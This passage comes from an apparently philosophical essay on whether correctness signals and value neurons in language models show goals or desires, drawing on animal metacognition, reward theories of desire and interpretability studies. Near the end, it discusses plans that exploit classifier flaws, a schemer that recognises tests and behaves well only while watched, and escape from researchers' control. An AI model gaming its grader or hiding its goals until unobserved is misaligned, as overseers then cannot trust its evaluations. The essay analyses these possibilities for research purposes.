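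Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, replies that animals learn not only from rewards but also from feedback that their own activity provides, such as how long a decision takes to settle. In experiments by Kepecs and colleagues, rats sorted mixtures of two odours by the stronger one and then had to wait several seconds for a reward. They could give up and start a new trial, so how long they were willing to wait showed how confident they were. For the same mixture, the rats' confidence differed between right and wrong choices, which a learned link between an odour and a reward could not explain. About a fifth of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, predicted the outcome, and Proust reports that their activity correlated with accuracy and not with expected reward.

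Goupil and Kouider found something similar in infants of 12 and 18 months. The infants saw a toy go into one of two boxes, pointed to a box after a delay, and then searched it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the researchers could measure how long each infant kept searching. This depended on both the delay and whether the infant had pointed to the right box. If persistence reflected only the strength of the memory, it should have depended only on the delay.

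These results make it likely that animals and infants have an estimate of their own accuracy that is distinct from the reward they expect. They are weaker evidence that the estimate contains a motive, because the rats were waiting for a reward and the infants for a toy. Another study that Proust cites is evidence that it does not. Zakrzewski and colleagues let monkeys collect tokens for correct answers, but one error wiped out the whole collection. Before answering, a monkey could cash in its tokens but then had to wait through a time-out, and the monkeys did this mostly when they were unsure. Proust concludes that they combined their uncertainty with what they stood to lose. But if the two have to be combined, they are different quantities. Similarly, when researchers change the payoffs in a memory test, people accept or decline different items but still rank the items by confidence in the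 same order.

Carruthers has also objected that Proust's notion of metacognition is too easy to satisfy, since the systems that guide an arm or merge sight with sound also predict and correct themselves. Proust replies that those systems work automatically, while metacognitive predictions give rise to conscious feelings that the agent can act on or ignore. This reply blocks the objection but makes the account harder to extend to language models. If conscious feeling separates monitoring from automatic correction, a correctness signal in a language model counts as monitoring only if the model has such feelings, and a probe cannot show that it does.

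### Confidence as a reward

Another way to connect monitoring with motivation does not depend on how anything feels. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that to desire something, P, for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward". Here, "reward" means whatever triggers learning from the difference between received and expected reward, the kind of learning that DQN does.

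Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If the smile makes Juan's brain release a positive learning signal, so that he becomes more likely to step back at such moments, then Juan desires the smile, or something it signifies, such as her approval. The desire is the standing arrangement by which a smile would produce the signal, rather than the momentary signal itself, much as a light bulb stays wired to its switch while it is off. On this theory, Quinn's man who turns on radios has no desire that a radio play unless a playing radio acts as a reward for him.

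On this theory, whether people desire confidence depends on whether confidence teaches them, and researchers have looked for this kind of learning. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, trained 29 women to judge which way a faint striped patch was tilted after seeing it for a tenth of a second. After each patch, the participants rated their confidence and then gave their answer, and nobody told them whether they were right. They still learned to make out fainter patches around the axis they had practised, but not around another, and the effect was detectable ten weeks later.

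The researchers explained this with a model in which confidence takes the place of reward. The learning signal is the confidence prediction error

δ = c − c̄

where c is the confidence on the current trial and c̄ is a running average of earlier confidence. Someone who is usually at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has an error of +0.2, and the brain then strengthens the connections that produced that percept. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area known for responding to unexpected rewards, rose and fell with this error. People in whom it did so more strongly also tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.40 on the left side of the brain. On the right it was 0.27, which was not significant. With 29 people this is suggestive, but it does not show that the signal caused the learning. Guggenmos and colleagues also leave open whether the signal would appear if nobody asked for ratings.

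Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, tested whether confidence also changes how much people value things. They analysed data from 64 people who played 11 rounds of a game. Each round used five new symbols worth different average amounts of money. On each trial, players chose between two symbols and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Most rounds had a middle stretch of 5 to 15 trials in which the players' winnings still counted but were hidden. During those stretches, their confidence rose, although they learned nothing new and their choices became no more accurate.

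The model that best fitted the choices was one in which the estimated value v of the chosen symbol changes by

v → v + γ(c − c̄)

where γ sets how strongly confidence affects value. A symbol that a player picks with more confidence than usual becomes worth more to her, so she picks it more confidently the next time. Players who learned faster from money also had a larger γ, with a correlation of 0.52, as one would expect if a single mechanism handled both. But when the players rated the symbols directly, the predicted change in value did not appear overall. Ptasczynski and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are subtle at best and could be a false positive.

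Research on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, also supports this view. The region belongs to what *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* calls a "brain valuation system", whose activity follows how much people want the options before them. In 2015, Lebreton and colleagues reported that confidence forms part of this valuation signal. *Reassessing VMPFC* (2015), a short commentary, describes the region as reflecting confidence automatically across a range of tasks. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* found that activity there during decisions matched people's confidence better than it matched the option values estimated with learning models.

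But value and confidence can share a brain region without sharing a signal. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, offered 28 people sums of money that came with painful shocks. While people considered an offer, activity in the region followed how much the offer was worth to them, not their confidence. The reverse was true when they committed to a choice.

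Together, the human studies give some support to the idea that confidence works as a reward when there is no other reward. If it does, the reward theory implies that people want to be confident, which is different from wanting to be right. The players in Ptasczynski and colleagues' study became more confident without becoming more accurate, and that would satisfy a creature that wanted only confidence.

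### A signal that does not teach

The reward theory fairly clearly implies that a correctness signal is no evidence of a desire to be correct if it plays no part in learning, even if researchers can read it. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a grader outside the model. If the model's internal estimate of its success has no effect on how training changes the weights, it does not make correctness a reward. The model may still desire whatever the grader rewards. On this theory, the signal is still no evidence of a desire to be correct if it affects what the model does, as it does in Gemma, because the man with the radios also has a disposition to act on a signal.

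Pober's revision complicates this verdict. Pober imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs before she tried them, because her brain was already set up to treat the taste as a reward. Pober therefore identifies desire with the reward that the system predicts rather than with what it treats as a reward once received. On this version, an estimate of future reward is a better candidate for a desire than it looked in the previous section. DQN's estimates fit this version rather well, because they predict reward, contribute to the error from which DQN learns, and guide its moves. A direction that a probe finds in a language model also predicts success, but Pober's version still requires the prediction to belong to a reward system and to be corrected by later rewards.

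Both versions describe brains, which continue to learn, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights before people use it. The theory leaves open whether such a model keeps the desires that training gave it, as Butlin says of agency, or has lost the system to which desires belong.

### What the motivation concerns

Even if evaluating one's own performance involves motivation, in language models as in people, it still matters what the motivation is for. Ana and Ben both feel sure that the answer is B, and this feeling leads them both to stop searching their memories. If Proust is right, the earlier argument was wrong to treat their confidence as only a forecast. But the motivation that comes with their confidence concerns their thinking about the question, and it does not explain why they then write different answers.

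Even "they want to know the answer" may be too strong. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, which develops Carruthers's account, distinguishes the function of curiosity from the goal that a curious creature represents. The function of hunger is to get nutrients into the body, but a hungry animal need not think about nutrients and may just want to eat what is in front of it. Similarly, the function of curiosity is to gain knowledge, but a young rat in a new maze may have only an urge to run along the corridors and sniff, without representing knowledge or even a question. A signal of ignorance sets off the urge, learning is rewarding, and the urge fades as the maze becomes familiar.

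The same reading fits a language model that rechecks a calculation when an internal signal of correctness is low. Its checking may have the function of producing right answers, because training favoured checking that did so. This does not show that the model represents being right as a goal, let alone that it prefers some state of the world that its answer could bring about. An urge to recheck that stops when the signal rises would produce the same behaviour.

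This reply would fail if it meant that motives to find things out affect only thought. The pigeons gave up food for information, and a person can be curious enough about a bear to stand her ground when she ought to run. Curiosity competes with other wants, and satisfying it often means changing something in the world. It differs from other wants in what satisfies it. A bear that turns over a log out of curiosity about what is underneath is satisfied even if it finds nothing, while a hungry bear is not. A model that keeps checking until its confidence is high resembles the curious bear, unless it also tries to make one answer true rather than another.

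## The view that goals are patterns in behaviour

The arguments so far have been attempts to find goals in a system's internal states, or in the training that produced them. Goal reductionists think these attempts are misguided. If talk of goals summarises what a system does across many situations, no single internal state can settle what its goals are, whether that state is epistemic, like a forecast, or conative, like an urge. Even if a component ranks the system's options and picks the best, the system may not have the goal that an observer would infer from that component.

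### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope defend that last claim in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by imagining a system that plans operations for a hospital. A language model generates N plans. A classifier trained on past plans, labelled by whether they led to malpractice suits, estimates the probability that each new plan will lead to one. The system adopts the plan with the lowest estimate.

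Belrose and Pope argue that avoiding lawsuits need not be this system's goal, even though a goal realist who looked inside it would find what looks like an explicit objective to avoid them and a search for whatever serves that objective best. Their reason is that the system's behaviour depends on the language model as well as the classifier. If N is 1, the classifier has no influence. If N is 20, the system picks the safest-looking of twenty fairly ordinary plans, and it is more natural to describe it as planning operations with some caution than as trying to avoid lawsuits. Belrose and Pope compare the classifier's effect to a Bayesian update, in which evidence shifts probability among existing possibilities.

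Belrose and Pope expect a very large N to turn up plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to make the planner ruthless about avoiding lawsuits. Suppose the language model writes one such exploitative plan in every thousand, and the classifier always scores it lowest. The chance that the system adopts such a plan is about 1% when N is 10 and over 99.99% when N is 10,000. Changing N can therefore switch the hospital from performing surgery to mostly cleaning, even though the classifier stays the same.

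On their account, the planner would not start hacking the server that runs the classifier or blackmailing administrators into cancelling surgery. The classifier responds to simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in the records, so another mention of cleaning would lower the score more than a mention of blackmail would. Tampering with the classifier also would not help a plan get selected, because the system ranks plans by the scores they get before anyone carries them out.

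The classifier estimates how likely a plan is to end badly, much as a probe estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong. Its estimates would work equally well in a system that picked the plan most likely to lead to a lawsuit. The planner therefore has a forecast of success and a fixed rule for acting on it, which is about as much as an experiment on a correctness signal could find. If Belrose and Pope are right about the planner, finding both in a language model would still not settle whether the model has goals.

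A realist could reply that the planner's goal is low scores, which describes its behaviour at large N fairly well. But a system that wanted low scores in the way people want things would find other ways to get them when it could, and the planner only ever picks from a list. Extending the example to trained networks is a more serious problem. Belrose and Pope admit that a real network would not search by sampling once and taking the minimum, though they expect its search to rely on an internal classifier in a similar way. A classifier that developed inside a very capable network might track lawsuits far better than one trained on old hospital records. The example shows that an internal objective can differ from what the whole system pursues, but not that it always will. Internal causes also fully explain the planner's behaviour, so a realist could accept the example and conclude that a goal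 depends on several components at once.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about what a frog is aiming at when it snaps at small dark things, which in its surroundings are usually flies. It could be aiming at flies or at black dots, and natural selection could not favour one aim over the other, because the frog would catch the same number of flies either way. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope side with Alex Rosenberg, who blames Fodor's assumption that the frog has a perfectly definite inner aim.

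The puzzle applies to urges as much as to forecasts. The nerve cell that triggers a frog's snap would fire for both flies and dots, so finding it would not show which of them the frog wants. Likewise, a signal that makes a language model recheck its work might be about correct answers or about answers that a grader will accept, which are nearly always the same in training.

### Desires without a signal

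A reductionist still has to say which patterns of behaviour amount to goals. One answer is interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Frankish used Dennett's version of this test to credit chatbots with a desire to play the chat game. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (the range of circumstances in which it makes predictions) and its tractability (how easily one can derive those predictions).

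Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts almost nothing, since nobody can tell when the apple will want to except by watching it fall. By contrast, someone who knows that a friend wants coffee can predict that she will buy a cup, that she will not want more after drinking a lot, and that she may want coffee again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will next go to a café. On this view, ELIZA, an early chatbot, has no wishes or opinions, even if it convinced someone for an hour that it did, because treating it as a lookup table would predict its mistakes better.

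Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can make a good case that language models have beliefs and intentions. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation based on the model's weights would be correct but far too unwieldy to use, while assuming that the model has a belief about Lu's job lets us predict most of these statements. They give a similar argument for intentions. When they asked a model for a story that gave a historical figure a new name, it called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". On standard theories, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it.

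Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationism requires no particular internal correlate of a belief or intention. They do not expect better research into models' internals to undermine the case for attributing beliefs and intentions to models, just as neuroscience has not shown that people lack beliefs. A model's behaviour could undermine that case, however. If a model contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would deny that it believed anything.

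Dispositional theories also do not require an internal signal. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1984 account, an agent desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that would probably bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. It believes something if it is disposed to act in ways that would probably satisfy its desires if that belief and its others were true. Because desire is defined in terms of belief and belief in terms of desire, an observer has to work out both together.

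Ben and Carla, the students who both write C, show how an observer can do this. Ben thinks the answer is B and wants to fail, while Carla thinks it is C and wants to pass. If a friend persuaded Ben that C was right, he would change his answer, but Carla would keep hers if she were told the same thing. An observer could find this difference in their dispositions without measuring their confidence, even though they gave the same answer.

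The experiment in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* comes close to such a test for language models. The researchers gave models chances to bring about outcomes the models had said they preferred, and measured whether the quality of their work changed. It changed when the prompt urged effort, asked them to play a role or contained cues of harmfulness, but not when it offered those outcomes. By Stalnaker's formula, this is evidence against the models having those desires, unless they did not believe the offer.

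Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. They leave open whether language models have robust dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of desire also requires. They find it natural to describe a coding agent in terms of desires and intentions when it splits a task into parts, runs tests and revises its plan after a failure. But its objectives come from the user's prompt, it often starts each session without memories, and its several layers of training and instructions may conflict.

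They think the most serious difficulty is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving one goal. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. If there are many agents, we can still attribute desires to them, but those desires would last only as long as a conversation. The hypothesis that the model aims to please the user is more informative, because it makes a testable prediction about how answers should change from one user to the next.

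Goldstein and Levinstein think internal evidence can matter too. They also consider representationalism, on which a belief or desire is an internal representation that plays the right role in producing behaviour. They expect this theory to be easier to apply to language models than interpretationism, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal activity but not to a person's.

### The dispute over language agents

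Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems have desires on almost any leading theory of desire. Their case concerns language agents, which combine a language model with software that stores observations, goals and plans as text and feeds the relevant parts back to the model. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in the plan.

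This behaviour fits Stalnaker's formula, because the character was disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce a successful party, given what it had observed. Interpretationists can point out that little besides the party connects its many conversations that day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the character satisfies representationalism too, because its memory contains meaningful English sentences about what it wants, and these help to cause what it does.

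The argument from stored sentences is realist about goals. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would give a network a separate goal slot, because keeping the rest of the network ready for any possible goal would take a lot of resources. But programmers have built something very like a goal slot into language agents. If they edited the line about the party, the same machinery would start working towards something else. They could also read the goal without training a probe.

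According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that something that seems to act purposefully does not have a mind if its every action is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about that action. This rules out a marionette, which might move exactly as a person would, because its movements depend on what the puppeteer thinks and wants. Language agents are not ruled out, because no designer had views about each of their outputs. The restriction is sensible, but it makes desire depend partly on what causes a pattern of behaviour, which a strict reductionist would have to resist.

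Butlin replied in *The agency in language agents*. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin questions whether such systems are agents at all, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. But according to the slides, Butlin accepts the Smallville characters as agents, and even thinks that representing goals explicitly brings them a step closer to having desires than animals are. Butlin then uses Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios but sees nothing good in it to argue that a state can combine with beliefs to produce action without being a real desire, and therefore adds two requirements.

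One requirement is that the system uses the state in practical reasoning, which is a process whose function is to find actions that serve the system's objectives. Training gives a language model the function of predicting text, and the model may or may not also have acquired the function of responding to a stated goal with actions that promote it. A model could convincingly continue a story about a party planner just because such stories are common in its training data. The other requirement is that the system acquires and revises its desires in a way that tends to make them fit together. People drop aims that keep frustrating them, and they can reflect on a desire and decide to resist it. The Smallville characters reflect on their memories, but their designers fixed their goals.

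To deal with compulsions, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, and not through habit or addiction. The party invitations meet this condition. But Quinn's man could reason skilfully about how to reach the next radio, so the condition excludes him only if turning on radios is not one of his basic goals, which still needs explaining. Butlin therefore seems justified in requiring more than a bare disposition.

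The requirement about acquisition is harder to accept. An exact copy of a person made this morning would have had no time to harmonise its desires, but it would be odd to deny that it wanted breakfast. The requirement about practical reasoning is more promising, and evidence from inside a language model could help to decide whether the model meets it. That evidence would have to show how the model uses a stated goal to select actions, not just how confident it is in them.

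The coherence that Butlin wants may matter even to people who look for goals inside a system. In *Representation and Agency* (Shea, 2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of holding back at a buffet because he wants to keep his friends' respect as well as eat. Someone who kept switching which of these aims to sacrifice for the other would undermine both. Accounts based on behaviour require some coherence from the start, since without it there is no pattern to interpret. Shea argues that realists about internal representations have to add it as a separate requirement. If Shea is right, even a realist who found a real, causally active signal in a model would need to know how it is weighed against everything else in the model before calling the model an agent with that goal.

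### Systems that differ only later

Realists reasonably reply that two systems can behave alike in every test and still differ in what they do afterwards. Their past behaviour cannot explain that difference, so it must come from something inside them.

A comment beneath Belrose and Pope's essay describes an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. A second agent that had learned to go for the coin would have behaved the same way on the training levels, running to the right and finishing at the coin. If someone then put the coin in the middle, the second agent would stop for it and the first would run past. The two agents would already have been different before anyone moved the coin, although they had behaved the same way in training.

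Belrose and Pope answer in a footnote that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation, and that a difference with no such effect would have no practical consequences. The relevant pattern therefore includes what a system would do as well as what it has done, as in Stalnaker's formula. The two agents differ in what they would do, so a reductionist can say that they have different goals without mentioning anything inside them.

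This answer is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with what Belrose and Pope say about frogs. They argue there that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters. The footnote's standard covers every possible situation. The agent that runs right behaves perfectly in the likely situations and badly in others, so it is aimed at the right thing by the standard used for frogs but not by the footnote's. People who worry about scheming are concerned with the situations that training leaves out.

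Another argument in the footnote is that goals depend on behaviour, which suggests that behaviour is more basic. But what a system would do depends on how it is built, since two agents facing the same screen cannot be disposed to move differently unless something in them differs. By the same reasoning, then, internal structure is more basic still. Belrose and Pope partly anticipate this objection by pointing out that a goal might also depend on circumstances outside the agent, in which case its internal state alone would not determine the goal. That is a reason to doubt that goals are purely internal, but internal causes remain just as important in explaining why one agent runs past the coin.

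The realist reply is limited because the internal cause of a hidden difference need not be a goal. The agent may run past the coin because it represents the right-hand edge as a place to reach, or because it has a habit of pressing the right-hand button. The case also doesn't show that hidden differences are hard to remove. According to the same comment, placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, even though many stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes.

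Moving the coin reveals what a video-game agent pursues because the agent does not know that it is being tested, but a capable schemer might recognise the test and take the coin. Byrnes, replying to the same essay, says that this kind of scheming is far beyond the game-playing agents, so their good behaviour after a small change in training is not much reassurance about a system that could scheme. Researchers may be unable to safely create the situation that would reveal such a system's goals, such as a real opportunity to escape their control.

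Reductionists therefore have as much reason as realists to look inside a model. They can deny that an internal state is the goal and still use it to predict what the model would do in situations that nobody has tried. Internal evidence is useful for this if it differs between models that will later act differently. A correctness signal may not differ, because a model that has the goal of giving right answers and a model that gives them only until it has a chance to do something else could be equally good at telling which of their answers are right.

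## What the signals in language models encode

How much a correctness signal could reveal about goals depends on what it represents. It would reveal more if it represented how good a right answer would be as well as how likely one is, and less if it represented a feature of the question that usually accompanies success, such as being short or about someone famous.

### State value in a small set of neurons

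Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for state value inside several open models. Let s_t be the question plus the first t tokens of the model's response, and let r(s_T) be 1 if the finished response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of s_t is

V(s_t) = E[r(s_T) | s_t]

which is the average of r over all the ways this model might continue. If a model finished the same half-written solution ten times and got it right seven times, the estimated value of that half-written solution would be 0.7.

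Their probe was a small network that took the activity of one layer and produced a single number. They could have trained it to predict the final result directly, but it might then have relied on fixed features of the question. They used temporal-difference learning instead, the method behind DQN, which compares successive predictions. During the response the error is

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

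with γ just below 1, and at the end it is r(s_T) − V(s_T). If the probe gives 0.7 before a token and 0.4 after it, the error is about −0.3, and training brings the two predictions closer together. Only the last prediction meets the actual result.

Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. They call each input a neuron, though it is just one number in the layer's list. On two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH500, the probe predicted success about equally well with under 1% of its inputs left. They call these remaining inputs value neurons. The predictions were only moderately good before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on MATH500 for four models. At the end of a response, on another set of maths problems, the AUROC mostly stayed above 0.8.

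Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict sudden changes in value. They split each response into paragraphs and had the model finish it many times from each break to estimate the value there. They then trained the probe on the paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. Again a few neurons were enough to predict the change, and they call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. The activation of one, number 1517 in layer 5, rose sharply when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dropped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. The general relationship is looser than these examples suggest, with an average rank correlation across layers of 0.28 in one model. Using the probe to choose among four candidate next steps still raised the average score of three models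 on MATH500 to 72.3%, from 66.1% with random choice.

### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths with reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, before and after they did this at layer 2.

| Test | Intact | Value neurons at zero |
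|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2 | 24.2 |

At layer 5, the same operation reduced MATH500 accuracy to 1.2%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6% on average over four layers, and zeroing neurons important to a next-token probe left it at 76.4%.

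Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. A probe trained on different responses might pick out different neurons, and the ones they picked may overlap with the few numbers in each layer that are always unusually large. They tested several known kinds of outlier, and intervening on the most damaging kind lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points at layer 2, compared with 38.2 points for value neurons. They are less cautious in their abstract than in their discussion, claiming "causal evidence" that the neurons encode information about reward.

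The pattern in the table might also arise simply because longer answers have more steps that can go wrong. If the damage gave each step a 5% chance of going wrong and a MATH500 solution took 14 steps, about 49% of the solutions that used to be right would stay correct, and accuracy would fall from 75.2% to about 37%. A factual answer that takes one step would stay correct 95% of the time, so accuracy on PopQA would fall only from 42.6% to about 40%. The step counts are invented, but the example shows that damage to something quite general could leave factual recall mostly intact. These neurons would still matter to the model's reasoning in a way that random ones do not, but perhaps for some reason other than the value they carry.

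Researchers could train a new value probe on the model's activity after removing the value neurons. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends this check for experiments that delete a single direction, because deleting the direction a probe uses does not remove the information the probe read. If the new probe could still predict success, the model would not have lost its estimate of value, and the drop in accuracy would need another explanation.

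Even if the neurons do carry value and the model does lose it, the drop in accuracy wouldn't show whether value is a forecast or a desire. Ana, the student who wants to pass, would do badly if she lost her sense of which answers were right or if she stopped caring, and an examiner who saw only her marks could not tell which had happened. Her mistakes might be more informative. A student who has lost her sense of how she is doing presumably keeps working and misses her errors, while one who has stopped caring leaves early or draws in the margin, but accuracy scores don't record such differences. A score of 1.2% doesn't seem to fit either case, since even a bored student gets some of the easy problems right. General damage to the model's reasoning seems more likely at that layer. Losing a wish to be right should also have hurt factual recall, unless recalling a fact takes too little effort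 for the wish to matter. But accuracy on PopQA, which tests factual recall, went up.

### Value as probability and value as worth

"Value", "reward" and "dopamine" all suggest that something matters to the model. Xu and colleagues say the names mark an analogy between computational roles and do not establish a biological correspondence. The analogy is weakest for learning, which matters most for desire. Dopamine in animals helps change what they do next time, and on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory this effect is what makes something a reward. The Qwen model's weights stayed fixed while it answered, so its dopamine neurons produced no learning. The researchers also found many of the same value neurons in the base model, before reinforcement learning. At the strictest threshold, 28% of the value neurons found in either the base model or the model in the table were found in both, against 0.5%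 expected by chance. If the base model had only learned to predict text, it is not an agent on Butlin's account, yet it already had much of the supposed reward system.

In reinforcement learning, "value" means expected reward, which depends on how likely an outcome is and how much it is worth. In these experiments, the reward r is always 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so value is the probability of being right. Suppose that one problem earns 1 point and the model has a 90% chance of solving it, while another earns 3 points and the chance is 50%. The expected reward is 0.9 for the first problem and 1.5 for the second. A signal that ranked the second problem higher would represent more than the chance of success. The experiments on monkeys that could lose their tokens varied the stakes in roughly this way, but Xu and colleagues did not.

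Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, come closer to separating success from worth. They had Claude write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. They then ran Qwen3-8B on these conversations and measured its internal activity on the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule. Their value axis is the average activity after the point where that paragraph satisfied the rule, minus the average before it. For 25 new rules, the axis separated activity before that point from activity after it with an AUROC above 0.95. On competition maths, it separated questions where the model's output affirmed its answer from those where it expressed doubt, with an AUROC above 0.75. It also tended to be higher for correct programs than for corrupted ones.

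They built a second axis, the boundary axis, by comparing the paragraph after the player's first success with the paragraph that earned it. To compare this axis with the value axis, they trained copies of the model to choose a certain word, such as "accordion", from a list. In ten of these copies, they measured how often the preferred word scored highest on each axis. On the value axis, the figure went from 19.3% before training to 20.2% after when the word appeared in the user's list, and from 24.1% to 35.9% when it appeared in the model's own reply. On the boundary axis, the figure rose in both places. Adding the boundary axis to an option in the user's list also made the original model choose that option more often, 44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%, but adding the value axis did not.

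Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course, and that the boundary axis tracks how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn approval. If they are right, one small model uses different directions to represent an estimate of success and something more like a ranking of options. This supports the view that correctness signals only track success, and suggests looking at the boundary axis for signals that do more. However, the evidence for the boundary axis is limited to ten words and a rise of about six points, and an estimate of likely approval could be another forecast rather than a ranking.

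*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* makes a stronger claim. The researchers trained language models in a maze with no emotional associations and extracted directions for rewarded and punished moves. The direction for punishment made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligned with concepts of negative emotion. The paper interprets this direction as part of an internal estimate of whether things are going well or badly for the system, "relative to its goals". The link with emotion is relevant because Proust and Carruthers look for valence in a feeling, and a bare probability has none. But a model could learn that link from text, since people who write about failing usually write about feeling bad as well. The phrase "relative to its goals" also assumes that the system has goals, although the same results would fit an estimate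 of how well a run through the maze is going under the reward rule.

### Features of the question

A probe that reads a model's activity before the model answers may detect little more than the question's difficulty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this by comparing the probe with another classifier, which they call an assessor. The assessor received only a numerical summary of the question's text, made by an unrelated OpenAI model, and a record of which questions the tested model had got right. They trained both classifiers on trivia and tested them on other subjects. The table shows the AUROC averaged over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

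| Questions | Assessor (text only) | Probe (internal activity) |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models, so much of what the probe detects there can be predicted from the question and the model's past results. The probe generalized far better to unfamiliar subjects, which is good evidence that it detects something about the model's relation to the question. A set of 160 examples was enough to find a direction that worked fairly well. The simplest candidate for what the probe detects is familiarity, which also contributes to the human feeling of knowing. Consistent with this, the model's most confident correct answers included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein.

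The failure on GSM8K suggests that there is no single signal of correctness for both facts and multi-step problems. Directions learned separately on the smaller sets of questions were mostly at right angles to one another, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as a sign that some of them reflect quirks of a particular set. A value probe that Xu and colleagues trained on MATH500 did transfer to GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.69, but question length alone gave 0.66. Over four models and two sets of questions, value neurons averaged 0.67 and question length 0.62, and for the smallest model length was the better predictor on both sets. Guessing gives 0.5, so most of the value neurons' advantage over guessing before the answer begins could come from a link between question length and difficulty.

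Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the same doubt about experiments in which models report on their own internal states. In one such experiment, researchers labelled sentences about right and wrong conduct by the activity they produced in a model. After seeing some of the labelled sentences, the model could predict the labels of new ones. But the labels also followed the meaning of the sentences, so the model might have predicted them without access to its own activity. Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before fitting the direction that defined them, so that the direction still described the model's activity but no longer matched the meaning. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

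Singh and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could detect when researchers had added a concept to its activity. It could, but it also reported tampering when the prompt merely told it to be obsessed with something. It did little better than chance when it had to identify whether its activity, its prompt or neither had been tampered with, so it may have detected only that something was odd.

These experiments did not test correctness probes, which don't need the model to report anything. Still, a probe's success may also rest on cues in the input, even if it looks like self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues add that even information found only in a model's internal activity would not establish introspection. A model also reads its own internal activity when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a process that represents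 another process in the same system and can fail separately from it, for instance by giving a right answer low confidence. The low score for Jim Carter's birth year fits this description, but a crude probe would make the same kind of mistake even if no process in the model had misjudged the answer.

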